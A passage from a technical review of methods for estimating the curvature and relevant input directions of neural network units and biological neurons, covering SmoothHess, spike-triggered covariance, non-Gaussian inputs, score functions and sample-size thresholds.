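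Large noise also mixes in behaviour from far away. A unit that returns z⁴ has no curvature at zero, but its smoothed version has a curvature of 12σ² there. Ji, Li and Song (2026) note in *A Formal Kinetic Theory for Zeroth-Order Newton Dynamics* that, for smooth functions, the difference between the smoothed Hessian and the original typically grows with the square of the noise size. They call this difference a bias because they want the Hessian at a point, but the smoothed Hessian is the right target for someone who wants to know how a unit behaves over a whole neighbourhood.

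Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) illustrated in *SmoothHess* how the estimated curvature depends on the scale of the noise. They trained a small ReLU network on points in a square. The target was ½x₁² + x₁x₂ within 0.6 of the centre, x₁x₂ from there to 1.2, and −5x₁x₂ further out. They then estimated the smoothed Hessian at the centre. With small noise, the curvature along x₁ and the interaction between x₁ and x₂ were both about 1. As the noise grew, the curvature fell towards 0, and then the interaction fell towards −5. For the target itself, the exact interaction is 0.85 at noise size 0.32 and −4.78 at noise size 1. The network could not fit the target perfectly, because the target jumps at distances 0.6 and 1.2, but the estimates changed in the expected order.

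In high dimensions, noise can move an input a long way while hardly changing its projection on any one filter. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. White noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each number moves the photograph a distance of about 55, the square root of 3,072, but typically changes its projection on a filter of length 1 by about 1. The noise can therefore make a picture unrecognisable before it is large enough to push a rarely active unit past its threshold.

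### Noise around zero or around a real input

Neuroscientists usually centre the noise on a neutral stimulus, such as uniform grey, which corresponds to x₀ = 0. One run then gives a single matrix describing the unit's average curvature over inputs that look like static. Researchers can also add the noise to a real input, such as a photograph. The matrix then describes the interactions that affect the unit's response near that photograph, and it may be different for another photograph.

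Centring the noise on a point x₀ other than zero can reveal curvature that is hard or impossible to detect with noise around zero. If the projection of x₀ on w is 3, the unit with b = 3 is at its bend, and its curvature at noise size 1 is 0.40 instead of 0.0044. For z³ − 3z, the curvature at a centre with projection t is 6t, which is zero only when t is zero. In a linear-nonlinear model, the smoothed Hessian at every centre lies in the same relevant subspace, so combining the matrices from several centres can recover directions that are missing from the matrix at one centre. Real photographs are far from Gaussian, but this doesn't affect the calculation at one centre, because the experimenter adds the noise and knows its distribution.

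The first-order counterpart of this local analysis is a popular way to explain image classifiers. The gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels is often visually noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that one pixel's derivatives fluctuated sharply as they changed an image by an amount too small for a person to see. To reduce the noise in the gradient, they added Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and averaged the resulting gradients. Noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged the maps by eye, since nobody knows the correct map for such a network.

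By the first-order form of Stein's lemma, SmoothGrad computes the gradient of f_σ at the photograph. The response-weighted average b estimates the same gradient, up to a factor, using only the network's outputs. The noise images that Borji and Lin averaged for each digit are similar to these maps, but they use a blank input instead of the photograph.

### SmoothHess

Averaging second derivatives in the same way would give zero for a ReLU network. Torop and colleagues avoid this by integrating by parts only once, so that one derivative stays on the network and the other falls on the Gaussian. For n perturbations δᵢ of size σ, their estimate is

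Ĥ = (1/(nσ²)) Σ δᵢ ∇f(x₀ + δᵢ)ᵀ

Torop and colleagues then average Ĥ with its transpose to make it symmetric. For max(0, z − b) around zero, the gradient is w when the unit is active and zero otherwise. With σ = 1, the average of z over all inputs, counting z as zero when the unit is inactive, is p(b), so the formula gives the right curvature without using second derivatives. An earlier version of this identity required a continuous gradient, which ReLU networks lack. They prove that the formula gives the Hessian of the smoothed function for any function whose steepness has an upper limit, which includes ReLU class scores, hidden units and softmax probabilities.

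They also give a bound on the number of samples. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error in the curvature along every direction stays within ε if

n ≥ (4/ε²) (K√d + √(ln(4/γ)/k))²

where d is the number of inputs, and K and k are constants that depend on the network and the noise. Halving the permitted error therefore takes four times as many samples. For fixed constants, n grows in proportion to d, but the constants can themselves depend on d, so the formula does not supply a sample size for a particular network.

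#### The four-quadrant test

Torop and colleagues tested SmoothHess on a case with a known answer. They trained a network to memorise Kx₁x₂, with K equal to 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants of a plane. At the centre, noise of any size falls equally often in each quadrant, so the interaction between x₁ and x₂ should be the average of the four K values, 2.5. SmoothHess gave about 2.5 at every noise size from roughly 0.06 to 1. Below that, its estimates reflected small irregularities in the network's fit.

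They compared it with the usual workaround, which replaces every ReLU inside the network with SoftPlus, a rounded version of ReLU. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows why some methods need a workaround. Integrated Hessians, for example, adds up second derivatives between a baseline and the input, and assumes that the function has them. The SoftPlus version gave 2.5 only for a narrow range of rounding. Rounding each hidden unit separately does not weight the surroundings of the input evenly, because later layers distort the effect.

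The test covers only the off-diagonal entry. Within each quadrant the target has no curvature along x₁ or x₂ alone, but its slope jumps at the axes, and these jumps give the smoothed target a curvature of 3.82 along each axis. The smoothed Hessian's eigenvalues are therefore 6.32 and 1.32, both positive, whereas those of a plain product 2.5x₁x₂ would be +2.5 and −2.5. Smoothing combines jumps in slope with gradual curvature, so the eigenvalues of a smoothed Hessian need not resemble those of the Hessian in any one region.

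#### Predicting a network's output near an image

The true interactions in image classifiers are unknown, so Torop and colleagues measured how well the smoothed gradient and Hessian predict the network's output near an image. They used both in a quadratic formula and averaged its squared error over a ball around the image. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and for each dataset tested a class score and a hidden unit in the last hidden layer at three radii. SmoothHess and SmoothGrad together had the lowest error in all 18 comparisons. The table gives the errors, in millionths, for class scores at the smallest radius, 0.25.

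| Local model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 0.96 | 0.65 | 980 |
| SoftPlus gradient and Hessian | 1.2 | 0.96 | 2,100 |
| SmoothGrad alone | 4.5 | 3.0 | 13,000 |
| SoftPlus gradient alone | 4.6 | 3.2 | 13,000 |

Adding second-order terms helped more than the choice of smoothing did. Across the 18 cases, the advantage over the SoftPlus Hessian ranged from 9% for a hidden unit on MNIST to almost fourteenfold for one on CIFAR-10. Tuning does not explain the advantage, since Torop and colleagues tried three noise sizes for their own method and more than a hundred settings for SoftPlus. But the errors varied widely between images. For the CIFAR-10 class score in the table, the standard deviation was nearly five times the mean, which suggests that a few images dominate the average.

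The test also favoured SmoothHess, because it measured almost exactly the error that the method minimises. The quadratic with the smoothed gradient and Hessian has the smallest mean squared error of any quadratic over the Gaussian noise, once its constant term is adjusted. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise with standard deviation r/√d in each coordinate lies close to a sphere of radius r, as do most points in a ball of that radius. The result shows that the estimates are accurate with a practical number of samples, but not that the interactions correspond to anything a person would recognise.

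In another test, the researchers used the quadratic formula to find small changes to an image that would make the classifier mislabel it. SmoothHess and SmoothGrad together gave the strongest attack, or tied for it, in 14 of 15 settings, but the improvement over SmoothGrad alone was often small. With changes of size 0.4 on CIFAR-10, for example, 15% of predictions stayed the same, compared with 17% for SmoothGrad alone.

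SmoothHess was also applied to networks that predict lung function from the curve of a patient's exhaled breath. A network with narrow filters had interactions mostly between nearby moments, while one with wide filters had interactions across longer gaps, as expected from their designs.

#### Cost and later work

The full matrix has d² entries, and each sample updates all of them. A CIFAR-10 image requires about 9.4 million entries. A typical ImageNet photograph, with 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, requires about 23 billion, or 91 gigabytes at four bytes each. Torop and colleagues suggest estimating only the leading eigenvectors. This should work because multiplying Ĥ by a vector v requires only the products δᵢ(∇f·v), which can be computed without storing the full matrix.

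Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, reduce the computation in another way. They start from one important pixel and compute its second derivatives with every other pixel, which form a single row of the Hessian. They keep the pixels whose entries exceed a threshold and repeat the process to build up a group. Segmentation software keeps the group within one part of the picture. They found SoftPlus interactions noisy, so they use a different rounded function, but they still smooth each ReLU inside the network. Their threshold selects only positive entries, so it ignores pairs of pixels that weaken each other's effect. They use the Hessian to find groups but not to score them, because its entries can be close to zero where the output has levelled off.

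### What gradients add

A gradient contains d numbers and an output contains one, so gradients usually give a better estimate from the same number of samples. Estimating the curvature of max(0, z) at noise size 1 takes about ten times as many outputs as gradients for the same accuracy. When a unit is nearly linear across the noise, the total squared error of the matrix is about 2d times as large with outputs as with gradients, or roughly 6,000 times for a CIFAR-10 image. Evaluating every perturbation δ together with its mirror image −δ cancels the error from the unit's linear part in both methods.

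Gradients can also make the covariance unnecessary. In a linear-nonlinear model, the gradient at any input lies in the relevant subspace. For a unit with a single direction, one nonzero gradient is enough to find w, even for z³ − 3z. Bruna and Hsu review methods that recover the subspace from the span of the gradients. Someone with full access to a network would therefore use a smoothed Hessian to measure the sign, strength and scale of interactions, and could find the subspace from gradients with less computation.

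The black-box version is necessary when an outside service returns only scores, or when part of the system has no usable derivative. It is also the only correct choice for outputs that jump, such as labels. For example, a unit that returns 1 when z is above 1 and 0 otherwise has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the SmoothHess formula gives zero. The weighted covariance gives the smoothed unit's correct curvature, 0.24. Spikes also jump, and a neuron does not supply gradients anyway.

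Zhu describes versions that use one, two or three outputs per perturbation. The three-output version is

(1/(2σ²)) [f(x₀ + σu) + f(x₀ − σu) − 2f(x₀)] (uuᵀ − I)

The bracket is zero for a linear function. The −I term is essential. Ji and colleagues show that a common version with uuᵀ in place of (uuᵀ − I)/2 is wrong even for quadratic functions, because it averages to 2H + tr(H)I. Here H is the true Hessian and tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal entries. For the unit z², whose true curvature is 2 along w and 0 elsewhere, this version gives 6 along w and 2 in every other direction.

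Small noise is risky if the outputs are inexact, for instance because a service rounds its scores. The formula divides by σ², so Ji and colleagues find that the variance from random errors in the outputs grows as 1/σ⁴, and their simulations show the same growth. Halving σ makes this variance 16 times as large but reduces the smoothing bias by only about a factor of four. Summed over the whole matrix, the variance also grows as d(d + 1). Rounded outputs may therefore make the finest details of a network's behaviour impossible to measure, whereas exact outputs allow σ to be as small as the question requires.

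## Inputs that are not Gaussian

If the inputs are Gaussian and there are enough of them, every eigenvector of M with a nonzero eigenvalue is a direction that affects the unit. With other inputs, the same calculation can pick out directions that have no effect on the unit and miss some that do, and collecting more samples does not correct these errors. This matters for trained networks because photographs, recorded speech and text are all far from Gaussian.

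### One feature that looks like two

Suppose a unit returns (w·x)², where w has length 1, and each of the two entries of x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The entries have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation, so whitening leaves them unchanged. Since x₁² and x₂² always equal 1,

(w·x)² = 1 + 2w₁w₂x₁x₂

Only the product x₁x₂ varies, which gives

M = [0, 2w₁w₂; 2w₁w₂, 0]

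The eigenvectors of M are (1, 1) and (1, −1) for every w. For w = (0.8, 0.6) the eigenvalues are +0.96 and −0.96, so the unit's single feature appears as two, one excitatory and one suppressive, and neither points along w. For w = (1, 0) the unit returns 1 for every input, so M is zero and the analysis does not detect the feature.

The error has a simple form whenever the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. If κ is the average fourth power of an entry, which is 3 for the bell curve, then

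M = 2wwᵀ + (κ − 3) D

where D is a diagonal matrix with entries w₁², w₂² and so on. The next table gives the results for w = (0.8, 0.6). The second eigenvalue should be zero, because the unit has only one feature.

| Distribution of each entry | κ | Eigenvalues of M | Angle between w and the leading eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | 2 and 0 | 0° |
| uniform | 1.8 | 1.37 and −0.57 | 5° |
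| +1 or −1 | 1 | 0.96 and −0.96 | 8° |
| Laplace (a sharp peak with heavy tails) | 6 | 3.69 and 1.31 | 10° |

The error is much smaller when a feature covers many entries than when it depends on only two or three. If w has equal weights on 100 entries of ±1, the eigenvalue is 1.98 along w and −0.02 in every other direction, which is close to the Gaussian result. The error may also have been small in the salamander experiment that used only two brightness levels, since its inputs had 60 entries.

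Part of the problem lies in the inputs rather than the estimator. A unit with w = (0.6, 0.8) gives the same four outputs as a unit with w = (0.8, 0.6), so no analysis of the outputs can distinguish them. When three or more weights are nonzero, the pairwise products wᵢwⱼ determine w up to its sign. A method that assumes a single squared feature could then recover w, even though w is generally not an eigenvector of M.

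### Spherical and elliptical inputs

The earlier proof relied on projections onto perpendicular directions being independent, a special property of Gaussian white noise. Samengo and Gollisch show that a weaker condition is enough. The input distribution only needs to be spherical, meaning that all inputs of the same length are equally likely. Gaussian white noise is spherical, and so are inputs spread evenly over the surface of a sphere.

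Their proof uses mirror images. Let v be an irrelevant direction of length 1. The mirror image of an input x is

x* = x − 2(v·x)v

It has the opposite projection on v and the same projection on everything perpendicular to v. The two inputs have the same length, so they are equally likely. They also have the same projections on the relevant subspace, so they produce the same response. They therefore get equal weight in the response-weighted average, which means we can add their contributions in pairs. Multiplying the matrix xxᵀ + x*x*ᵀ by v gives

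(v·x)x + (v·x*)x* = (v·x)(x − x*) = 2(v·x)²v

Everything except a multiple of v cancels, so v is an eigenvector. The same argument applies to every irrelevant direction, including the sum of any two, so they must all have the same eigenvalue. A similar pairing shows that the weighted mean lies in the relevant subspace, so subtracting it doesn't change this result.

The proof fails at its first step when each component of the input is ±1. For w = (0.8, 0.6), the irrelevant direction is (0.6, −0.8), and the mirror image of (1, 1) is (1.24, 0.68), which is not one of the four possible inputs.

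The eigenvalue that the irrelevant directions share need not equal the variance of the inputs. Samengo and Gollisch simulated a cell that fired when either of two projections was far from zero, using inputs from the surface of a 20-dimensional sphere with variance 1 in each direction. The 18 irrelevant eigenvalues clustered around 0.8 instead of 1. Each input's squared projections add up to 20, so inputs with large projections onto the relevant directions had smaller projections onto the rest. The same total puts the two relevant eigenvalues at about 2.8. Testing for any departure from 1 would have marked all 20 directions as relevant. The correct test is whether an eigenvalue departs from the level that most eigenvalues share, which works only when irrelevant directions greatly outnumber relevant ones.

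Non-Gaussian inputs can also change the link between M and curvature. For the unit (w·x)² and spherical inputs of variance 1, M = 2c wwᵀ + (c − 1)I, where c is the average of x₁²x₂². For Gaussian inputs, c = 1 and M equals the average Hessian, 2wwᵀ. For any other value of c, M differs from the average Hessian, but w is still an eigenvector of M whose eigenvalue differs from the others.

An elliptical distribution is a spherical one stretched along some axes. For such inputs, Samengo and Gollisch take the eigenvectors of C_all⁻¹C_spike instead of those of C_spike − C_all. Each eigenvalue is then the variance before spikes divided by the variance among all inputs. They tested both versions on inputs from the surface of a 20-dimensional ellipsoid with variance 16 along two axes and 1 along the rest. The simulated cell had two relevant directions, almost perpendicular to the long axes. The ratio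 gave the correct two outlying eigenvalues, but subtraction gave four. Keeping only the inputs that precede spikes multiplies the variance along every irrelevant axis by the same factor. If that factor is 0.8, subtraction leaves −0.2 along a short axis and −3.2 along a long one, which looks like a strong suppressive feature. For a unit with continuous outputs, the equivalent procedure is to whiten the inputs, compute M, and measure each eigenvalue from the common level.

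One ambiguity remains when all inputs have the same length. The squares of each input's entries add up to a constant, so a response that depends on x₁² could equally depend on the sum of the other squares. Samengo and Gollisch suggest preferring the smaller subspace or repeating the experiment with a different input distribution. Repeating the experiment is easy with a network, because the experimenter only has to vary the length of the inputs.

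Few natural datasets are elliptical. The result is more useful for designed inputs, such as random images that all have the same contrast.

### Strongly correlated Gaussian inputs

Even Gaussian inputs can cause problems in a finite sample. Aljadeff, Segev and colleagues (2013), in *Spike Triggered Covariance in Strongly Correlated Gaussian Stimuli*, simulated a visual neuron receiving Gaussian noise with the same covariance as patches of natural photographs. Nearby pixels are so strongly correlated that one direction, roughly the overall brightness of the patch, has far more variance than any other. The paper calls this direction the coherent mode.

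The sampling error of a variance estimate is proportional to the true variance. With 10,000 spikes, the estimate of a variance of 100 has a standard error of about 1.4, which is larger than the effect of a feature that doubles a variance of 1. Sampling error therefore leaves a difference between C_spike and C_all along the coherent mode, which widens the range of eigenvalues that could arise by chance. In the simulation, no eigenvalue fell outside this range, although the variance along the neuron's true feature was much smaller than random spikes would have produced.

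Whitening does not fully solve the problem if the covariance is estimated from the same limited data, because the estimated eigenvectors are mixtures of the true ones. Aljadeff and colleagues made the method at least ten times as sensitive by looking for significant directions only in the subspace perpendicular to the coherent mode. This correction was also crucial for their recordings from salamander ganglion cells. However, the test ignores any preference along the coherent mode itself.

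An experimenter who generates the noise can avoid the difficulty. Correlated Gaussian inputs with covariance C are white noise u multiplied by the square root of C, so the analysis can use u directly. The whitening is then exact, and the variance is the same in every direction.

### Weights derived from the input density

When the inputs come from a dataset, the experimenter can't choose their distribution but can try to correct for it. The integration by parts behind Stein's lemma also works for other smooth densities. If p(x) is the density and falls to zero smoothly at large distances, then

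E[f(x) T(x)] = E[∇²f(x)], where T(x) = ∇²p(x)/p(x)

The second-order score function T replaces xxᵀ − I and equals it for Gaussian white noise. It is related to the first-order score function, S(x) = −∇log p(x), by T = SSᵀ − ∇S. *Score Function Features for Discriminative Learning* (2014) presents score functions as a way to obtain derivatives of an unknown function from inputs and labels.

The method requires a density with two derivatives, which many inputs lack. Inputs that take only the values ±1 have no density. A uniform density is flat inside its range, so T is zero there. The sudden drop at the edges makes the formula invalid.

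Another difficulty is that scores can be very large even when the inputs are not. Yang, Balasubramanian and Liu (2017), in *On Stein's Identity and Near-Optimal Estimation in High-dimensional Index Models*, illustrate this with a gamma distribution that has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.45. Its score is S(x) = 5 − 4/x, which has a standard deviation of 2.9. The second-order score is

T(x) = 25 − 40/x + 12/x²

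For a gamma distribution with shape 5 and mean 1, the second-order score p″(x)/p(x) is −3 at a typical input of 1 but exceeds 125 for inputs below 0.2, about 0.4% of the total. A few inputs can therefore dominate the average of response times score. Yang and colleagues cap extreme scores and responses, which introduces a small bias but makes the estimate much more stable. Their second-order theory also assumes that the average sixth power of the score is finite, but it is infinite for this gamma distribution.

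The hardest part in practice is finding the input density p. Yang and colleagues assume that p is known and that the input's entries are independent. They argue that p could be estimated accurately in most cases, because the estimate requires only inputs, not responses, and a mixture of enough Gaussians can approximate almost any distribution. Their argument is optimistic for photographs with thousands of correlated pixels. T also depends on second derivatives of p, which are harder to estimate than p itself.

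*A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the second-order score to find which entries of an input affect a response. The method averages yT(x), takes the leading eigenvectors, and keeps the entries with large weights in them. Its guarantees apply to Gaussian inputs, but the paper also reports simulations with inputs from a t-distribution, which has heavier tails. With 2,000 samples and a first step to screen out unpromising entries, adding more irrelevant entries barely affected accuracy. The t-distribution used here is an easier case than the gamma distribution because its score never exceeds about 1.5 in size, which limits the influence of extreme inputs.

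Du and colleagues also applied the method to genetic data from 755 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease. They used the Gaussian score, although a genetic variant normally takes only three values (zero, one or two copies). The ±1 example suggests this is less risky than it sounds. The two false directions in that example still involve the correct entries, and whenever the entries are independent with mean 0, M is zero in every row and column that belongs to an irrelevant entry. But neighbouring variants are often correlated, and an entry can still go undetected, as x₁ does when w = (1, 0).

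### Searching for informative directions

Instead of correcting an average, one can search for maximally informative dimensions, as Atencio and colleagues did in cats. The search projects every input on a candidate direction and compares the distribution of projections z before spikes with the distribution for all inputs. It measures the difference in bits per spike:

I = Σ P(z | spike) log₂ [P(z | spike) / P(z)]

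where the sum runs over the bins of a histogram. Any peculiarity of the inputs affects both distributions, and the ratio accounts for it. A projection can't contain more information about the spikes than the full input does. If the cell has a single relevant direction, that direction achieves this maximum whatever the distribution of the inputs.

With several directions, the histogram is too large to fill, because six directions with ten bins each make a million bins. The experimenter must also choose the number of directions in advance, and the search can stop at a local maximum. *Analyzing multicomponent receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli* simulated a visual cell with two filters and found that the search had to optimise both together when the inputs were natural. The cat experiments with the ripple stimulus found the first filter and then the second, so the division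 of information between the two may partly reflect the ripple.

Rajan and Bialek search instead for a "stimulus energy", a number xᵀKx computed from the stimulus x and a symmetric matrix K. The response can be any function of this number. An auditory neuron that averages sound power over a long time has many relevant directions but only one stimulus energy, so the histogram needs just one axis. They recovered K for a simulated neuron of this kind from its responses to zebra finch song, with an error below 5% of the difference between two unrelated random matrices.

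The main difficulty is now estimating the matrix K rather than the histogram. For an input with d entries, K has about d²/2 free parameters, or 4.7 million for a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels. Rajan and Bialek found that the number of spikes needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They also warn that the search for K may have many local maxima. In one run, an intermediate estimate captured nearly all the information but looked completely different from the true matrix, so high information alone doesn't show that an estimate of K is right.

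### Fitting a quadratic model

Maximum noise entropy replaces the search with a model that is easier to fit. Among all models that match the measured mean response, STA and STC, it chooses the one that is otherwise as random as possible. For a cell that either fires or stays silent, this is the S-shaped function of a quadratic that Lu and colleagues fitted to mouse neurons. The fit adjusts the matrix J until

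Σ P(spike | xₙ) xₙxₙᵀ = Σ yₙxₙxₙᵀ

where yₙ is 1 for a spike and 0 otherwise. Both sums run over the same inputs, so correlations in the inputs appear on both sides, and J has to explain only what the inputs leave unexplained. The problem has no false maxima, which makes the fit reliable.

*Second Order Dimensionality Reduction Using Minimum and Maximum Mutual Information Models* (Fitzgerald, Rowekamp and colleagues, 2011) compared these methods on two simulated visual cells that responded to natural photographs. It also tested a search for the most informative quadratic function, which is close to the stimulus-energy method. The table gives the overlap between the recovered and true subspaces, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical).

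| Method | Cell with two features | Cell with six features |
|---|---|---|
| Spike-triggered covariance | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Maximum noise entropy | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Most informative quadratic function | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Maximally informative dimensions | 0.98 | too many to attempt |

Spike-triggered covariance was the least accurate method for both cells. Maximally informative dimensions worked best with two features but could not handle six. The quadratic search did worse than maximum noise entropy, although it is more flexible and should in theory have done at least as well. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that it got stuck at local maxima.

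Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that neither quadratic method is guaranteed to work if the response does not match the structure of the model. Spike-triggered covariance does not need this match when the inputs are Gaussian. The quadratic methods allow other inputs, but only by making assumptions about the response. A unit with continuous outputs needs a different fit, such as ordinary least squares. No fit can supply information that the inputs lack. For example, if two inputs take only the values ±1, x₁² and x₂² never vary, so the diagonal of J remains undetermined.

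The number of parameters is still a problem. In a low-rank fit, J can contain only a few features, so the fit estimates those features directly. For inputs with 1,200 entries, this reduces the number of parameters from about 722,000 to about 25,000 if J has at most 20 features. Kaardal, Theunissen and Sharpee (2017), in *A Low-Rank Method for Characterizing High-Level Neural Computations*, added a penalty that removes unnecessary features. They tested the method on two simulated neurons with four features and correlated inputs:

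| Overlap with the true subspace | Little noise in responses | Very noisy responses |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank fit | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Full fit | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Spike-triggered covariance | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The low-rank restriction matters most when the responses are noisy. A network usually returns the same output for the same input, so the first column is more relevant to networks, and there the full fit did almost as well as the low-rank fit. But responses that the model can't describe would act much like noise.

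Kaardal and colleagues also analysed 50 neurons from the auditory forebrain of zebra finches. The low-rank model predicted new responses better than a model with a single linear filter for 37 of them. The covariance model did worse than the single-filter model for all 50. With the low-rank restriction, the fit can again have local optima. A strong enough penalty guarantees the best overall solution, but it shrank the features of a simulated neuron about a hundredfold and distorted them. Kaardal and colleagues therefore gave up the guarantee and chose the penalties by testing predictions on held-out data, which could take up to a day per fit.

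### Valid statistics and relevant inputs

All these remedies are for inputs that the experimenter can't replace. This is often the case with high-level neurons, which Kaardal and colleagues describe as unresponsive to noise. Neurons can also adapt to the kind of stimulus they receive, so the relevant subspace for noise may differ from that for natural scenes. A trained network with fixed weights does not adapt, and it returns a number for every input. If it accepts arbitrary numbers as inputs, the experimenter can use true Gaussian noise, and the simple covariance needs no correction.

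Gaussian noise may reveal behaviour that never matters on real data. Suppose two networks only receive inputs of ±1. One computes (0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂)² and the other 1 + 0.96x₁x₂. Both return 1.96 when the signs agree and 0.04 when they differ, so their outputs are identical on these inputs. Testing with Gaussian noise gives eigenvalues of 2 and 0 for the first network, and 0.96 and −0.96 for the second. Both results are correct, but they differ only because of inputs that neither network will receive in use.

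Noise can also miss what a unit does with real data. Suppose a unit returns

(k₁·x)² + max(0, k₂·x − 10)

where k₁ and k₂ are perpendicular and have length 1, and k₂ is a broad, smooth pattern. With white noise of variance 1, the projection on k₂ practically never reaches 10, so the analysis finds only k₁. Smooth patterns vary much more in photographs. If the projection on k₂ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 20, the second term is active for 31% of them. For similar reasons, noise images never trigger many of the classes in an image classifier.

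An eigenvalue that stands out clearly under Gaussian noise is good evidence that the unit is sensitive to the corresponding direction, but weak evidence that the direction matters for the inputs the unit normally receives.

#### Noise with the mean and covariance of the data

A modest improvement is to generate Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the data. The projection on k₂ then has a standard deviation of 20, as it does for photographs, and the second term becomes visible. The proof for Gaussian inputs still holds, and the whitening is exact because the experimenter generated the noise.

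Gaussian noise can match the average brightness of natural images and the correlations between pairs of pixels, but it doesn't reproduce edges or objects, which depend on relationships among many pixels at once. It also lacks the heavy tails common in natural signals. Suppose a unit is active when a projection of its input is more than four standard deviations above the mean. Gaussian noise activates the unit about once in 32,000 inputs, while data that follow a Laplace distribution along that direction activate it about once in 570.

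Directions in which the data hardly vary cause as much trouble here as they did for the fly filters, because matched noise hardly varies in them either. Samengo and Gollisch recommend leaving out directions whose variance is below a small fraction of the largest, such as 5%. This is reasonable for describing a unit's behaviour on typical data, but it leaves out any sensitivity the unit has to rare, fine patterns.

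#### Noise around real inputs

Adding Gaussian noise to real inputs keeps the unit close to the conditions in which it normally operates. Averaging the smoothed Hessians at all the photographs in a dataset gives

(1/σ²) E[f(x₀ + σu)(uuᵀ − I)]

where the average now runs over both the photographs x₀ and the noise u. This is the average Hessian over a slightly blurred version of the data. The second-order score function would give exactly the same matrix for the blurred data, but only to someone who knew their density. Here the experimenter needs to know only the noise, so the hardest step in the score method disappears.

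One noisy copy of each photograph is enough for an unbiased estimate. Subtracting the unit's output for the original photograph, f(x₀), leaves the average unchanged and removes the variation between photographs, which would otherwise add much error. Curvatures of opposite sign at different photographs can still cancel in the average, so separate groups of photographs are worth examining too.

For networks with continuous inputs, adding Gaussian noise to photographs is probably the best compromise. The statistics are valid at every photograph, and the photographs determine which regions of input space are studied. However, noise large enough to reach the bends in a ReLU network may still make the pictures unrecognisable.

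#### Noise in the latent space of a generator

Some networks generate realistic images from a latent vector z of Gaussian random numbers. The experimenter can pass the generated image G(z) to the unit under study and treat z as the input. The Gaussian proof applies exactly to the combined function f(G(z)), even though the images look natural.

The disadvantage is that the analysis describes the generator and the unit together. By the chain rule, the Hessian of the combined function is

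Jᵀ(∇²f)J + Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ) ∇²Gᵢ

where J is the table of first derivatives of the generator, Gᵢ is the i-th pixel it produces, and ∇²f is the unit's own Hessian. The second term comes from the generator's curvature and can be large even for a unit that is perfectly linear. If a pixel's brightness is z₁², for example, a unit that simply reports that brightness appears to have a quadratic feature. A useful control is to run the same analysis on simple linear measurements of the image, such as its average brightness, and see how much second-order structure they seem to have.

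The unit may also depend on a single direction in pixel space but on nearly all the entries of z, because the generator spreads each pattern across its latent vector. The assumption of a small relevant subspace then holds for x but not for z. The analysis also cannot show how the unit responds to kinds of images that the generator never produces.

#### Noise in hidden activations

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. Gaussian noise can't be added to a token, but the model converts each token to a vector of continuous numbers and passes further vectors from layer to layer. The experimenter can add Gaussian noise to one of these vectors, holding its original value h fixed, and record a unit in a later layer. The Gaussian argument is then exact, and M gives the smoothed Hessian with respect to h.

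Probing with noisy activation vectors requires access to the model's internals, so it is no longer a black-box method. The recovered directions lie in the space of activations, and a person still has to work out what they mean in terms of text. Some of the noisy vectors may also be impossible for any text to produce, which brings back the problem of relevance. Matching the noise's covariance to that of real activations helps, but it can't ensure that the vectors are realistic.

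Many language models also rescale their activations to a standard length before each layer. Random noise in many dimensions tends to be roughly perpendicular to the original vector. If it is also as long as that vector, rescaling shrinks the original vector to about 71% of its size. The measured curvature then reflects the rescaling as well as any interaction between features. Smaller noise reduces this effect, and comparing several noise sizes shows how large it is.

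A researcher can instead vary the tokens themselves. Let xᵢ be +1 if position i keeps its original word and −1 if a neutral word replaces it, with each choice made at random. These are the ±1 inputs again, so the eigenvectors of M are unreliable and its diagonal is always zero. But each off-diagonal entry correctly measures the average interaction between two positions, as the 0.96 does in the two-entry example. Reading the matrix entry by entry therefore shows which pairs of words affect the output jointly.

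## How many inputs are needed, and how chance directions are ruled out

A covariance matrix computed from a finite sample always has some directions of high variance and some of low variance, even if the unit ignores its input. For example, Gaussian noise images of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, have 784 entries. The covariance of 10,000 such images, picked at random, has eigenvalues from about 0.52 to 1.64, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. With 100,000 images, the range is still 0.83 to 1.19. An eigenvalue is evidence of a feature only if it lies outside the range expected by chance.

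### The spread of chance eigenvalues

The variance along a direction chosen in advance is easy to estimate. With N inputs, its standard error is √(2/N), or 0.014 for 10,000 inputs. But the eigenvectors are computed from the sample itself. The largest eigenvalue is the sample's highest variance along any direction, so finding it means searching a 784-dimensional space for the direction in which the sample happens to vary most. The effect is extreme in very small samples. For example, 500 inputs span at most 500 of the 784 dimensions, so their variance is exactly zero along at least 284 perpendicular directions.

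For white noise with d entries and N inputs, where N is larger than d, nearly all chance eigenvalues lie between

(1 − √(d/N))² and (1 + √(d/N))²

These are the edges of the Marčenko–Pastur distribution, which Aljadeff and colleagues use to describe sampling error in the spike-triggered covariance. The range between them depends only on the ratio of d to N. A 32 by 32-pixel colour photograph has about four times as many entries as an MNIST digit, so getting the same range takes about four times as many inputs.

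The formula can also serve as a significance test. *Uncovering the organization of neural circuits with Generalized Phase Locking Analysis* uses the same distribution, instead of a large set of artificial datasets, to test a different matrix, which measures how spikes relate to slower electrical signals in the brain.

### The detection threshold

A real feature can be lost inside this range. Suppose that the selected inputs have variance 1 + δ along one relevant direction and 1 along all others. As d and N grow, an eigenvalue separates from the rest only if δ is larger than √(d/N), or equivalently if

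N > d/δ²

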